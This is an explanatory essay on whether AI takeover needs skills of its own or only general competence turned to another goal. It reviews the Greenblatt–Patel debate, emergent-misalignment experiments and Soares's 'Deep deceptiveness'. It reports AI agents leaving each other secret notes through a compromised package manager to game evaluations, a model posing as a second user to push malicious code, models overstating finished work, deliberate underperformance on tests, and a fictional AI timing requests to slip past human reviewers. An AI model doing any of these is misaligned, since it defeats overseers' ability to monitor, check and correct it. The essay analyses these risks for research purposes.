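# Does AI takeover require special skills, or only general competence turned to another goal?

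## What exactly is in dispute?

Writers on AI risk use "takeover" to mean that AI systems gain lasting control over the main sources of power (armed force, money, infrastructure and government) against the will of the people who held them. This has never happened. The AI systems that companies sell in 2026 write software, answer customers' questions and carry out tasks on the web. Researchers disagree about what else such a system would need to take control if it became much better at this work. Some think it would need only the goal of doing so, while others think it would also need abilities that ordinary work does not teach, such as coordinating in secret, deceiving its overseers and waiting for years.

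Suppose an AI system runs a manufacturer's supply project for a year. It forecasts demand, signs up suppliers, negotiates prices, reroutes shipments when a port closes, and hands parts of the job to copies of itself. If the same system instead pursued control for itself, first over the company's resources and later over far more, much of the work would be the same. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025), a textbook chapter, illustrates this overlap with an AI supply-chain manager that might line up backup suppliers, hold on to computing resources of its own and resist a shutdown at a critical moment, simply because these steps keep the goods moving.

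The system's employers, who can read its logs and switch it off, want the supply project to succeed, but they would stop a bid for control as soon as they understood it. The system would have to hide its plan from them, recruit other AI systems without anyone noticing, and wait until a move would work. The dispute is over whether this takes new abilities or only those the supply project takes, used against different people.

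### Competence, capability and propensity

General agentic competence is broadly usable skill at understanding a situation, planning, acting, learning from results and correcting errors in pursuit of a goal. "Agentic" refers only to behaviour. Grey and Segerie count a chess program as an agent because it steers towards checkmate whatever its opponent plays, and they leave aside whether it has desires. But a chess program is competent only at chess. The supply manager's skill is general because it would serve many other goals.

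Takeover is narrower than "loss of control", the phrase more common in regulation. In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) count control as lost once developers can no longer reliably predict or steer a system, so a system could qualify just by being erratic. They also distinguish passive loss, in which people delegate decisions until oversight becomes impractical, from active loss, in which systems work against oversight. Only active loss raises the question of special skills, because a system doesn't need skills for taking power if people hand it over.

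Capability, what a system can do if it tries, is also distinct from propensity, what it tends to do. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) gives a workable test: a model has a capability if it would usually succeed if it tried, barring unfavourable conditions. A model may know how to teach someone to make a bioweapon and still decline to do so. This dispute is about capability. Both sides can assume, for the sake of argument, that a system's goal leads it towards takeover, but they disagree about how well it would pursue that takeover.

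*PropensityBench* (2025) found a correlation of only about 0.10 between models' safety scores and their ratings on LMArena, a widely used measure of general language ability. This is not evidence that dangerous abilities develop apart from general ability, because the safety scores measure what models are inclined to do, and a very able model may have little inclination to do harm.

Capability and propensity are also hard to separate in practice. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) reports that systems with similar capabilities performed differently on tasks because of differences in propensities such as risk aversion, so an evaluator may mistake the effect of a propensity for a missing skill. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* warns that the worst behaviour found in an assessment is only a lower bound on the harm a model could do. Evaluators try to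 uncover what assessments miss through elicitation, which means using prompting, tools or a small amount of training to bring out an ability the model already has.

### How models acquire their abilities

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes how developers build current models in stages. In pre-training, a model processes billions or trillions of examples, much of it text that people wrote, and picks up broad knowledge from the patterns. In supervised fine-tuning, developers train it further on chosen examples from a particular field. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, and the training process strengthens whatever earned a reward. The reward may come from people's ratings or, in fields such as mathematics and programming, from checking the answer, for example by testing whether a program works. Tasks whose results developers can check easily and reliably are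 called verifiable, and developers can train models on them at scale. Developers then add software that gives the model memory, a browser and other tools. Together, the model and software form an AI agent, which can plan and act over many steps with little supervision.

These stages could contribute to a takeover in different ways. Human text contains many accounts of conspirators, spies and patient swindlers, so a model learns a lot in pre-training about how such people operate. But developers choose what a model practises. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel describes a supply chain of companies that build training environments in which models learn to navigate a web browser or write financial models in Excel. In an August 2026 debate with Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, Patel said that no training curriculum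 will have included taking over the world.

If so, skill at takeover would have to come largely from transfer, meaning that training on one kind of task improves performance on another. Some transfer clearly occurs. Greenblatt suspects that a random sample of a current model's training tasks would look very different from the work people give it, and that transfer mostly makes up for the difference. It is much harder to say how well transfer works for tasks even less like those in training.

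### Three abilities and their lawful relatives

Covert coordination means several AI systems working together while hiding their cooperation from the people responsible for them. Patel gave an example in the debate with Greenblatt. By OpenAI's account, agents inside the company broke into a software package manager and used it to leave one another secret notes that helped them do well on evaluations. People took more than a month to notice. The closest lawful equivalent is teamwork. Copies of the supply manager also leave each other notes, about a late delivery or a doubtful invoice, but any manager may read them. To coordinate secretly, the copies would also have to find a channel that nobody watches, or write messages that look innocent to anyone who does.

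Deception of overseers needs a closer definition, because "deception" covers a wide range of behaviour. *From Hallucination to Scheming* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) defines it as producing outputs that systematically induce or maintain false beliefs in whoever receives them. The paper's scale runs from behavioural deception, a side effect of training, to strategic deception, in which a system selects the misleading output because it advances an objective. A model deceives behaviourally when, for example, it invents a citation because training rewarded text that looks like one. A takeover would require strategic deception, aimed at developers and evaluators in particular. For example, a system might fail a test of its hacking skill on purpose so that its developer will release it.

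Negotiation is a lawful skill related to deception. The supply manager may conceal the highest price it would pay, and everyone involved expects that. Some cases fall between bargaining and deceiving an overseer. Greenblatt recounted one from a test by the UK AI Security Institute, in which a model (Anthropic's Mythos, as he remembers it) offered a software project a change containing malicious code. When the project's maintainer refused it, the model opened a second account and posed as another user who needed the change. This was strategic deception, but the target was a bystander. Overseers are harder to fool because they may have the system's logs and can rerun the test.

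Strategic patience means keeping to a long plan and passing up early gains until conditions favour acting. Greenblatt imagines future AI systems that share a memory store people cannot read, and use it to advise their successors to lie in wait and take over much later. Managing a long project requires similar patience. The supply manager, for example, rents a warehouse in March that it will need in November. But it can report progress every month and learn from its mistakes, whereas a system lying in wait gets no feedback on the takeover itself. It can also be hard to tell whether impatience reflects a system's capability or its propensity. A system that takes a small gain early may have failed to see the better plan, or may have seen it and been disposed to take the quick reward.

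### Three meanings of "distinct"

Calling any of these a distinct skill can mean three things, and people who argue about takeover do not always say which one they mean.

It may mean only that the task is different. Misleading an auditor is not the same task as placing an order for steel. Nobody denies this, and it settles nothing, because steel-buying also differs from scheduling lorries, and one system may do both well. Catalogues of dangerous properties establish distinctness in this thin sense and no other. Uuk and colleagues, for instance, assess the evidence under eight headings:

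- agency
- autonomous replication
- goal misgeneralisation (pursuing an unintended goal in new circumstances)
- persuasion
- reward hacking (gaming the measure of success)
- self-preservation
- situational awareness
- strategic deception

Some of these are abilities and others are closer to tendencies. Listing them separately helps evaluators design tests, but it does not show whether a single course of training would produce all of them at once. Uuk and colleagues acknowledge that they did not model how the properties work together. Their overall verdict, that the evidence makes loss of control "weakly plausible", is a rating of the quality of 19 studies of systems available up to mid-2025 and does not address whether the abilities develop together.

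"Distinct" may also mean that a system must learn the ability separately. On this reading, a system could practise planning, bargaining and debugging indefinitely and stay poor at concealing a plan, because the practice never rewarded concealment. Somebody would have to train it to conceal, or it would have to learn by trying and risk discovery. This claim about transfer is wrong for concealment if ordinary training alone reliably makes models better at it.

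The claim that takeover requires special skills may also mean that a necessary ability can lag far behind the others. On this reading, ordinary training improves the ability, but slowly, so a system could be an expert programmer and still lie clumsily. Researchers call this unevenness jaggedness. Greenblatt says he struggles to name a cognitive task at which AI hasn't improved at all, but he still expects systems to be "quite a bit less good" in some domains than in others.

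Only separate learning and lag matter to the dispute. The company that employs the supply manager might wonder whether the system could turn on it. If deception is merely a different task, the system might already be good at it. If deception needs its own training, the company is safe from it until someone provides that training or the system finds a way to practise. If deception lags behind the system's other skills, there is a period of unknown length in which the system does valuable work but can't carry out a plot successfully.

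Whether an ability must be learned separately is also a different question from whether it lags behind other abilities. An ability may improve without any dedicated training and still trail the others for years. If an ability needs only a little dedicated training, its lag would last only until somebody spent a small sum on fine-tuning. When so little training is enough, it is hard to say whether the training taught the ability or only elicited it.

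### The positions

On the redirected-competence view, an AI good enough at ordinary long and difficult work could attempt takeover with the same abilities, given a different goal. In *Deep deceptiveness* (2023), Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argued that if deceiving people would advance an AI's objectives, that is a fact about the world, and developers will have built "a general engine" for exploiting useful facts of every kind. On this account, the AI would not need a separate mechanism for deception. Ajeya Cotra worked from a similar premise in *Without specific countermeasures* (2022). She assumed that training larger models on more and harder tasks, with no specific training in conspiracy, would eventually produce systems able to advance science by themselves, and that developers would continue past the point where such systems could defeat humanity "if they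 were so inclined".

The view is only about the ability to mount a serious attempt. Whether the attempt succeeds would depend on defences, access and how many systems took part. "Good enough" is also a high standard, and a system that can handle a week's programming without help may still not meet it.

On the distinct-skills view, takeover requires abilities that general agentic competence does not sufficiently provide and that must be learned separately. Patel comes close to this view in the debate with Greenblatt, though his examples come mostly from politics and business. He doubts that skill gained on verifiable tasks will carry over to persuading a president or running Google, since developers cannot easily build training environments for such work. Someone who holds this view can accept that AI will become capable and that some skill transfers, but thinks too little transfers to the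 particular abilities a takeover would depend on. Patel treats the extent of transfer as an empirical question.

A middle view is that some of the abilities come with general competence and others do not. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) gives this view some support. It says that planning, communication and technical skill may reinforce one another, but that strong performance on a reasoning task does not show that a system can plan or act reliably. Greenblatt holds a graded version of the view, with transfer in almost every area but more in some than in others.

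Anyone in this middle ground also has to say which abilities a takeover requires, because an AI's lack of a skill protects people only if the AI can't take over without it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* notes that several moderate abilities may be enough in the right combination, and Greenblatt argues that AI systems sufficiently good at research, robotics and manufacturing could transform the world even if they remained bad at politics.

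Companies will pay for a system that manages suppliers, but few customers want one that plots against its owner. This lack of paying demand, which gives developers little commercial reason to train an ability, is called commercial neglect. If takeover depends on abilities that must be trained separately, neglect could hold those abilities back for as long as it lasts. But neglect offers little protection if those abilities come with general competence, because customers are paying for general competence.

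## Why might general competence be enough?

The case for the redirected-competence view is short enough to set out in full:

1. Training an AI on useful work makes it good at solving problems in general.
2. Deceiving or outmanoeuvring people sometimes works, and whether it works is a fact about the situation.
3. A general problem-solver finds what works.
4. So an AI that is good enough at useful work could attempt a takeover with the skills it has, if its goal changed.

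Few people would deny that deception sometimes works. An AI supply manager that wants to keep a contract may do better by hiding a late shipment, whether or not anyone trained it to hide things, though it may do worse if the customer is tracking the delivery. The rest of the argument is less certain. Training might produce many separate skills and little general problem-solving ability. An AI might find a deceptive plan but carry it out badly, and an AI with a new goal might keep its old bad habits.

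### Does useful work train general problem-solving?

In *AGI Safety from First Principles* (2020), the AI researcher Richard Ngo described two routes to general AI. On the task-based route, developers train AI systems separately for each job. On the generalisation-based route, an AI uses what it learned elsewhere to do a new job with little or no training for it. GPT-3, for example, learned to predict text and could then handle many other language tasks. Ngo expected task-based training to work well where data is plentiful. But running a company yields too little data, because the results of decisions can take years to appear, so an AI chief executive would have to generalise from other work.

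A takeover is like the chief executive's job in this respect, since there are no past AI takeovers to train on. If AI systems improve only at the tasks they are trained on, they will be poor at takeover until somebody trains them for it. But if they learn to run companies by generalising, the same ability would probably serve unlawful ends too. Developers currently use both routes, and Patel and Greenblatt disagree about how far skills carry over from one job to another.

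Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and Nate Soares respond to the objection that intelligence is really many skills by agreeing that it is, but they say the skills overlap substantially. In *Doesn't intelligence consist of multiple skills?*, on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they imagine a man who composes better music than his sister, while she writes better novels. Nobody can say which of them is smarter. But if she were better at two thousand things and he at one, they say it would be silly to insist that they were equally smart. They argue that AI systems are likewise improving at an ever wider range of skills and will eventually surpass people at some of immense practical importance.

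This is a good answer to someone who thinks "smarter than a human" is meaningless, but a weaker one to someone who holds the distinct-skills view, because a takeover might depend on the one thing the sister does badly. Yudkowsky and Soares assert that the skills overlap but don't measure how much, and AI's success at many other skills doesn't show that it is good at concealment.

*Isn't ChatGPT already a general intelligence?*, written in mid-2025, offers the guess that GPT-5 reasons less generally than a child and may make up for this with a vast number of shallow memorised patterns. It says nobody knows whether closing the gap would take more scale, one new algorithm, or four. A participant in the online discussion of *It's really difficult to get AIs to be dishonest or evil* similarly guesses that current systems have a great deal of "crystallized" intelligence (accumulated knowledge)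 and rather little "fluid" intelligence (the ability to work out something new). If that is right, a system could do a lot of valuable work before it became the general problem-solver that the argument depends on.

Yudkowsky and Soares give one reason to expect useful work to build the right kind of ability. Persistence in pursuing a goal helps with a wide range of tasks, so they expect training on those tasks to produce it. The supply manager that keeps looking for a port after three have closed is learning persistence, which doesn't depend on what the goal is.

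### How an AI might find deception by accident

Soares wrote *Deep deceptiveness* partly for researchers who hoped that developers could simply train AI systems not to deceive. Its central story concerns an AI that is helping to design something like a bacterium with a diamond-like shell, and that sends batches of experiments to a biology laboratory run by people. Its developers have trained it against deceptive outputs. As a result it has internal mechanisms, in effect a filter, that detect the beginnings of a deceptive thought and shut the thought down. The trouble then develops in steps:

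1. The AI has a useful habit of simplifying a plan and looking for flaws in the simple version. When it does this with an unusually long batch of instructions, it notices that longer instructions have led to longer delays at the laboratory.
2. The delays come from human operators, who read long instructions and often reject them. The AI has no memory of the rejections, because its developers kept them out of its training. Going by the delays alone, it estimates a chance of more than 1% that this batch will lock up the laboratory for 200 years.
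3. The filter would stop any thought about how to avoid the operators' review. But a thought about how to avoid a delay is ordinary troubleshooting, so it passes. The AI works out that unfamiliar instructions cause longer delays, and that the delays vary with the kind of questions the operators ask that day. Once the operators enter the reasoning, the filter cuts it off.
4. A monitoring process, whose job is to restart stalled work, tries a technique that has helped elsewhere: translate the problem into an abstract form and solve it there. The problem becomes a network of points and weighted links, of the kind the AI uses for strategy games and for routing traffic. Some of the points stand for operators, and the weights represent how carefully each one tends to check.
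5. A search of the network finds a solution, which is to wait for a particular weekday and send the request after a dozen or so much smaller ones. The filter does not react, because it never learned to recognise deception in this form.

The AI now has a plan for slipping its instructions past the people who are supposed to check them. It then translates the solution back into ordinary terms, finds that it had all the knowledge it needed from the start, and begins to investigate why it cannot think about certain topics.

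Soares calls the story fanciful and does not expect real AI reasoning to look like it, but he does expect that habits which are harmless and useful on their own can combine into deception. Developers can train an AI to avoid openly deceptive thoughts without making it much worse at its work. But training it never to combine its habits in new ways would make it far less capable, because much of its intelligence comes from making new combinations.

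An AI can also follow a strategy without having the concept of it. A commenter on *It's really difficult to get AIs to be dishonest or evil* applies this to instrumental convergence, the tendency of many different goals to be served by the same means, such as money or avoiding shutdown. An AI could pursue these means without thinking about instrumental convergence, just as a chess program can play an endgame without the concept of an endgame.

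One reader of Soares's essay replied that his AI uses all its intelligence on the biology and none on being honest. An AI that also wanted to be honest might use the same ingenuity to spot and drop plans that amounted to deception. Another reader suggested a filter that translates every plan back and forth before judging it. These replies may well show how an AI could be kept honest, but they are about its propensity to deceive. Neither reader denied that a capable AI could find the deceptive plan if it were willing to use it.

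The essay makes a good case that deception doesn't require a separate module, but it leaves open whether the AI would deceive well. Soares stipulates that the plan would work, and he gives his AI favourable conditions. The AI has a record of earlier batches and delays, so it can learn the operators' habits as it would learn the quirks of a machine, and it has to deceive them only once. But overseers who suspected a takeover would change their behaviour in response to what the AI did.

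The AI in the story also misunderstands its situation, since the 200-year delay it is trying to avoid does not exist. An AI with Soares's "general engine" for exploiting useful facts may still get the facts wrong.

### The robot army and the sloppy conspirator

In an online exchange in 2026, Greenblatt imagined AI systems that could, with no human help, run all the research and manufacturing for "a robot army that greatly outstrips early-2026 conventional militaries". He expects that the same abilities that would let these systems build and operate a military well would also let them take over.

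The argument is persuasive partly because of its strong assumptions. Greenblatt describes systems much more capable than people in nearly every relevant respect, which he considers plausible within the next 10 to 20 years. They would also already have the weapons, so they would need far less secrecy than a supply manager that controls some warehouses and a budget. He still expects complications. Developers might reward some AIs for reporting on others, though this could produce constant false alarms, and AIs with different goals might fail to agree on a plan.

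The exchange grew out of a 2026 post for Redwood Research, *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, in which Greenblatt wrote that models often oversell their work, play down problems and claim to have finished when they haven't. He had mostly used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, on long, difficult tasks whose results were hard to check. Opus 4.5 tended to skip the trickier parts of a large project and then produce a long list of accomplishments that implied it had done everything.

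A commenter on *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* found the AIs' carelessness encouraging. The commenter argued that any AI takeover would involve a large conspiracy among AI agents, and that no conspiracy in history had succeeded with such careless members. Results are easy to check in software, but almost everything else a conspiracy has to do is hard to check, so the commenter asked why the sloppiness that spoils research would not also spoil a takeover plan. The commenter offered an imperfect comparison to Elizabeth Holmes, whose complex deception about her blood-testing company lasted for years but failed because the product never worked.

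Greenblatt replied that the answer depends on why the AI is sloppy. If it is incompetent, it would botch a takeover too. But it might be able to do the job well and be trying to do something else, such as making the work look good. He thinks current systems are somewhere between the two, and noted that they already try very hard on difficult tasks whose results are fairly easy to check. An AI that could run a robot army would be sloppy or dishonest only where that served its own ends.

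Evidence from users supports his view that both causes are at work. When Greenblatt asked a model whether it had completed all its instructions, it typically admitted at once that it hadn't. So it could recognise the gap, though it may not have done so before he asked. In the same comments, a programmer who uses Opus 4.6 reported that it often rejected the proper fix for a problem as too much work and patched over the symptom. When told to undo the patch, it carried out the proper fix, usually in less time than the patch had taken, which suggests misdirected effort. But the programmer had never seen it complete a certain kind of code reorganisation that involved more than about a hundred places in the program, which looks more like a limit on its ability. These are anecdotes from a few heavy users, and nobody in the exchange measured how much of the sloppiness each cause explains.

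In either case, redirecting an AI's competence redirects its faults as well. Greenblatt's reply works best if an AI's effort depends on its goal, so that one that wanted to take over would stop cutting corners. But in the Redwood Research post, Greenblatt speculates that much of this behaviour, perhaps most of it, comes from a jumble of motivations that happened to do well in training, rather than a single coherent aim. A new goal would not necessarily remove those motivations.

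Suppose the supply manager has learned to report that a warehouse is ready without checking the roof. If it and its copies began to plot against the company, one copy might report that a secret channel was safe without testing it, and the others might believe the report. Something similar already happens in ordinary work. Greenblatt has often seen models get a key fact wrong, apparently because another model's output misled them. Models acting as reviewers have also occasionally accepted work that involved cheating, even when he told them what kind to look for.

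How long these faults would hamper a conspiracy depends partly on whether developers fix them, as customers want them to. In the post, Greenblatt gave about a 70% chance that the problems he described would be greatly reduced within a year, and about a 45% chance that they would be virtually eliminated. He thought similar faults would very likely persist on tasks that are very hard to check, where human experts often disagree. Much of a takeover plan would be hard to check in advance, so AIs planning one might still make these mistakes long after they had become reliable at more easily checked work, such as spreadsheets.

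The reader accepted that AIs with superhuman skill at hard-to-check tasks would no longer be sloppy at them, but doubted that AIs which were still sloppy could equip an army. Even basic military procurement involves many judgements that are hard to verify, and other AI systems might be trying to swindle the buyer. The remaining disagreement is about timing. Sloppiness offers some protection if AI systems acquire great power while they are still sloppy, but very little if they must become reliable before anyone gives them that power.

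### How little training changes an AI's conduct

The argument also requires a change of goal, and not every change would be enough. The philosophical critique *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) notes that "misalignment" usually means only that an AI has goals or behaviour that people did not intend or do not want. In one experiment, an agent trained to open chests with keys also developed a goal of collecting keys. That goal was unintended, but collecting keys does not require disempowering humanity. The critique argues that catastrophe would require something much stronger, such as an AI that values some achievable goal enough to outweigh the disvalue of disempowering people.

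Experiments on emergent misalignment show how easily a model's conduct can change. In emergent misalignment, a model fine-tuned on a narrow kind of bad behaviour also behaves badly on unrelated matters. Jan Betley and colleagues discovered the effect in 2025 when they fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, on 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code. The model began to give malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming.

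Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI extended the result in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They had GPT-4o write 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance. For each question they produced a correct answer, an obviously wrong one and a subtly wrong one, and they trained separate copies of the model on each set. They tested the copies on 44 prompts and counted an answer as misaligned if it showed an intention to harm or control people, or promoted something illegal or unethical. Training on wrong answers produced misalignment in every field, while training on correct answers did not. When the researchers asked a copy trained on bad car maintenance advice for quick ways to make money, its ideas included robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting.

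Training on health advice produced some misalignment when 25% of the answers were subtly wrong, though with insecure code it took 75%. The researchers also used reinforcement learning to reward o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, for inaccurate answers. Broad misalignment still appeared, even though a reward carries far less information than a set of written examples. Wang and colleagues suggest that the training drew on something the model already contained.

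To find out what that was, they used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into components that people can often interpret. The component with the most control over misalignment responded strongly to quotations from morally questionable characters, so the researchers named it the "toxic persona". Strengthening it made ordinary GPT-4o give misaligned answers, and weakening it in the misaligned copies reduced their misalignment. Their explanation is that models learn many characters from human text, and that training on bad answers makes a model more likely to act like the bad ones.

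Later work also supports this explanation. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026), Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues studied four models with publicly available weights and found that strengthening a single component could produce misaligned answers up to 62% of the time. They then searched a million web documents for text connected with these components and found recurring stories about villains, domination and harmful agency. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026), Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues could predict from a model's internal activity before the narrow training how well aligned its answers to particular questions would be afterwards.

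These experiments support the redirected-competence view in one way. GPT-4o already had the knowledge of how a Ponzi scheme works, since thousands of pieces of bad advice about cars would not teach it that. The training changed how it used the knowledge. Developers can therefore make a model behave harmfully without giving it new abilities, and they could do so by accident.

But the effect may be fragile. Wang and colleagues also trained GPT-4o on real mistakes by people, such as faulty maths solutions and insecure code from public projects. Misalignment was below 1% once they excluded models that had become incoherent. They could also reverse the misalignment caused by insecure code with no more than about 200 examples of secure code. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports a similarly quick recovery that depended largely on the length of the training answers. After evening out the lengths,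 the researchers could repeatedly push models back and forth between good and bad behaviour. They conclude that the effect is considerably more brittle than earlier work implied.

Even a robust effect would not show that a model can competently pursue a long plan. The main test consists of short answers to 44 prompts. Suggesting a bank robbery takes much less skill than committing one, and no model in the test had to keep a plan going, hide it or adjust it when something went wrong. In the reinforcement-learning experiments, models also became more incoherent as training went on, so Wang and colleagues had to use versions from before the incoherence passed a set limit. Their models that had learned to cheat on programming tasks come a little closer to what a takeover would need. These models scored zero on the main test but became more deceptive on others, for instance confidently answering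 questions that required tools they didn't have.

The character that emerges is also bad at conspiring, because anyone reading its answers would notice something was wrong. Wang and colleagues strengthened the toxic persona and described the resulting answers as being in the style of a comically evil character. When a user wanted money quickly, the original GPT-4o suggested freelance writing, coding and design. An AI waiting for a chance to take over would have good reason to suggest the same.

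## Why might takeover need abilities of its own?

An AI that tried to take control would have to do several things that no employer asks of it. People who think these things would require special abilities argue that nobody can practise a takeover, that training for useful jobs leaves an AI weak at other tasks, that people would fight back, and that superior intelligence helps less over long periods than in short tasks.

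### Nobody can rehearse a takeover

AI models became good programmers after developers set them huge numbers of programming tasks with checkable results. Patel credits much of this to the human experts who helped prepare the tasks. In the debate with Greenblatt, he said that without them it would have been very difficult in 2022 to make GPT-3.5, the model behind the first version of ChatGPT, better at coding. He expects the same difficulty with political and commercial skill. He isn't sure how, without data about such work, anyone would build an AI that could enter Texas politics in the 1940s and outmanoeuvre Lyndon Johnson.

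Such data is hard to make. Developers can let a model attempt a programming task thousands of times inside an isolated computer, but Patel pointed out that they can't do the same for running a successful business or negotiating a trade deal. A takeover would be even harder to practise. The supply manager from the earlier example may handle hundreds of late shipments in a year and learn from all of them, but if it tried to take control and failed, it probably wouldn't get another chance.

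Greenblatt replied that an AI doesn't have to know a job before it starts. Developers could teach it to learn quickly by training it in many unfamiliar settings where it has limited resources, has to work out what is going on, and is left worse off by its mistakes. Such an AI might arrive at TSMC, the Taiwanese chipmaker, knowing little about the work, and learn the engineering on the job.

Patel doubted that intelligence would be enough. He said that a very bright graduate of a top university who suddenly had to negotiate a deal with Iran wouldn't know what to do. Greenblatt thought that someone with a gift for picking up new subjects would do a pretty good job after time to train, talk to people and practise, because "most domains are fundamentally pretty shallow". His answer partly supports Patel's point, since the negotiator would still need practice first.

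Greenblatt's most concrete evidence of fast learning comes from software. By his estimate, a current model can learn as much about a large, unfamiliar program in an hour as a person learns in a few weeks. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 3.7 Sonnet, which are several generations older, learned perhaps as much as a person does in a day. But the current model's understanding then levels off well below that of a programmer who has worked on the program for two years. These are one researcher's impressions. Also, unlike a government or a board of directors, a program stays the same while a model reads it, and its text contains nearly everything that determines its behaviour.

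Greenblatt contrasts mathematics and physics, where progress can depend on abstractions that are very hard to grasp, with shallow fields, where people get ahead through many small improvements. But small improvements require feedback. When Patel asked which part of AI research was least verifiable, Greenblatt named decisions about the largest experiments, because researchers get only a few tries. An AI attempting a takeover might get only one. AI companies reduce the difficulty by testing ideas on small models first. An AI might similarly test its methods on small matters, for instance by hiding a trivial mistake from its overseers, but every test would risk discovery.

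The two men agree that their dispute is about how well skills transfer from verifiable tasks to open-ended human affairs. Greenblatt argues that they transfer substantially, citing models' large improvement at work that is hard to check, including essay writing. He concedes that Mythos may still be significantly worse than a typical professional at some parts of a job. But developers can also train a model on essays directly, by asking people to rate them, so some of this improvement isn't transfer.

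Patel and Greenblatt also disagree about what the market for training data shows. Patel cited a report that Google was paying close to $2 billion for Mechanize, a company that builds training environments, as a sign that expert knowledge is valuable. Greenblatt replied that AI companies spend perhaps 10 or 20 times as much on computing as on data. He also guessed that AI would be about as good at AI research without the most recent growth in expert-made data. Patel compared data to oil, saying that oil is 1.5% of the economy but the economy would stop without it. Spending on data can't settle how much it matters, because a model might depend heavily on a small amount of data about politics.

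Patel had assumed that training strengthens only the particular tricks that earned a reward, so he was surprised to hear about the model that opened a second account to argue for its own malicious code. This looked to him like something entirely new. The trick failed because the project's maintainer still refused the code. Greenblatt guesses that looking closely at such cases would usually reveal something fairly similar in training, but he also thinks models generalise further from their training than they used to.

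### Specialists and generalists

Another argument is that developers fix the faults that spoil an AI's work but have less reason to fix the rest. Bobby Fischer believed wild conspiracy theories and was still a superb chess player. An AI built to manage warehouses might likewise be brilliant at that job but hopeless at things no customer wants from it, including takeover.

To take over, an AI might need to keep secrets from its employer, which it doesn't need to do in approved work. It would also need strategic planning, getting people to cooperate, computer security, engineering, research and the running of large organisations. Companies want AI to be good at all of these, and an AI could do them with its employer's approval. The usual argument that takeover needs no special abilities relies on this overlap, and it is persuasive about most of the work. Taking control of a country has much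 more in common with running a multinational company than chess has with judging conspiracy theories.

Sceptics also doubt that one system could be good enough at all of those jobs, since no person comes close to being the best in the world at every one. In a relay race, a champion swimmer, a champion cyclist and a champion runner would easily beat the best triathlete, who has to divide training time among three sports. General chatbots have likewise played chess far worse than Stockfish, which only plays chess.

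A triathlete trains for three sports and usually loses to the specialists in each, but general AI models seem to face this problem less. GPT-4 was better than GPT-3 at nearly everything. Sceptics answer that children also improve at nearly everything between the ages of 10 and 20, yet adults still specialise. Even so, a generalist AI could surpass the best human specialists without being the best AI in any field. Specialisation would then protect people only if the specialised AIs were on their side.

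In *Reframing Superintelligence*, K. Eric Drexler (2019) described a future in which most AI would be specialised. He argued that people should think of advanced AI as a large collection of services that perform tasks, rather than as a single mind with goals. Translation is his example of a service that could become superhuman and remain safe. Developing new services would itself be a service, so the collection could gain almost any ability people asked for. AI agents would be one kind of product among many, and progress wouldn't depend on them.

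If AI developed like this, the abilities for a takeover might all exist without any one system having them. A person or an AI would have to combine them and keep the plot secret. Drexler thought that collusion among AI systems would be fragile and easy to disrupt, and that competition would give companies little incentive to hand their strategic decisions to AI. A takeover would then also require secret coordination, which is separate from skill at any of the services.

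The AI industry has followed Drexler's description only in part. Companies sell AI for particular tasks, but Patel says the industry is packing abilities for many sectors into what is basically one model. The same model may translate contracts for one customer and write software for another, so one narrow job is little guide to what it could do. Drexler argued that a system can have broad knowledge of the world and still keep to a narrow task, and he warned that AI services could make it easier to build dangerous agents.

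### People fight back

A rival company may change its prices once it works out how the supply manager bids, whereas a storm doesn't change course because the manager has forecast it. AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI risk case*, an essay from a research group that studies the future of AI, describes an imagined world in which this kind of response happens everywhere. Much better advertisements soon meet much better resistance to advertising. AI prosecutors and AI defence lawyers are both superb, so trials turn out much as before. Companies settle into a new balance after a few rounds of attack and defence.

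The people who adapt would also have AI tools. In the essay's example, an AI agent that makes pictures would have been much faster than a person in 2015, but perhaps hardly faster than a person using the art software of late 2022. By the same reasoning, we should imagine an AI plotter facing a security team with its own AI. Skills learned from dealing with helpful suppliers and forgetful customers might not prepare the plotter well for such a team.

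Secrecy makes learning harder as well. If the supply manager's forecast is wrong, the warehouse runs short and somebody complains. But if the manager lies to an auditor, it can't ask whether the lie was convincing. Silence may mean that the auditor believed it, or that the company is suspicious and waiting to see what the manager does next. The company could even plant false records to see how the manager reacts. An AI that had apparently deceived people twenty times might only have learned what its overseers were willing to let pass.

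AI Impacts also gives a good reply. Some tasks leave little room for improvement, such as noughts and crosses, where no machine can beat a competent person. But in a contest against an opponent who adapts, a side gains by being better than the other, however good the other already is. AI agents may also keep a large advantage over people with tools when a situation changes quickly. And people can adapt only to what they notice, and they were slow to notice the secret notes that OpenAI's agents left one another.

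An AI might also get some feedback on deception from its own developers. Greenblatt described developers who catch a model cheating and train it not to, but miss other cheating and reward it by mistake. The model may learn to be honest, or it may learn to cheat only where nobody will find out. Patel objected that most children punished for stealing biscuits don't grow up to be patient thieves. Greenblatt agreed that punishment would teach some honesty and said the result depends on how much cheating developers fail to catch. If they miss a lot, ordinary training gives an AI practice at deceiving the same people it would have to deceive to take over. But most of that practice would be in hiding bad work already done, which is easier than hiding a plot that is still under way.

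People would also learn from a failed attempt to seize power. Governments would tighten security and watch for the same method, which would make the next attempt harder. But if an AI waited for a better moment, a more powerful AI with other goals might appear first. Some AIs might therefore act too early and alert people to the others. However, people would probably rely on AIs to watch other AIs, and if the watchers had the same faults as the AIs they watched, they might join the takeover.

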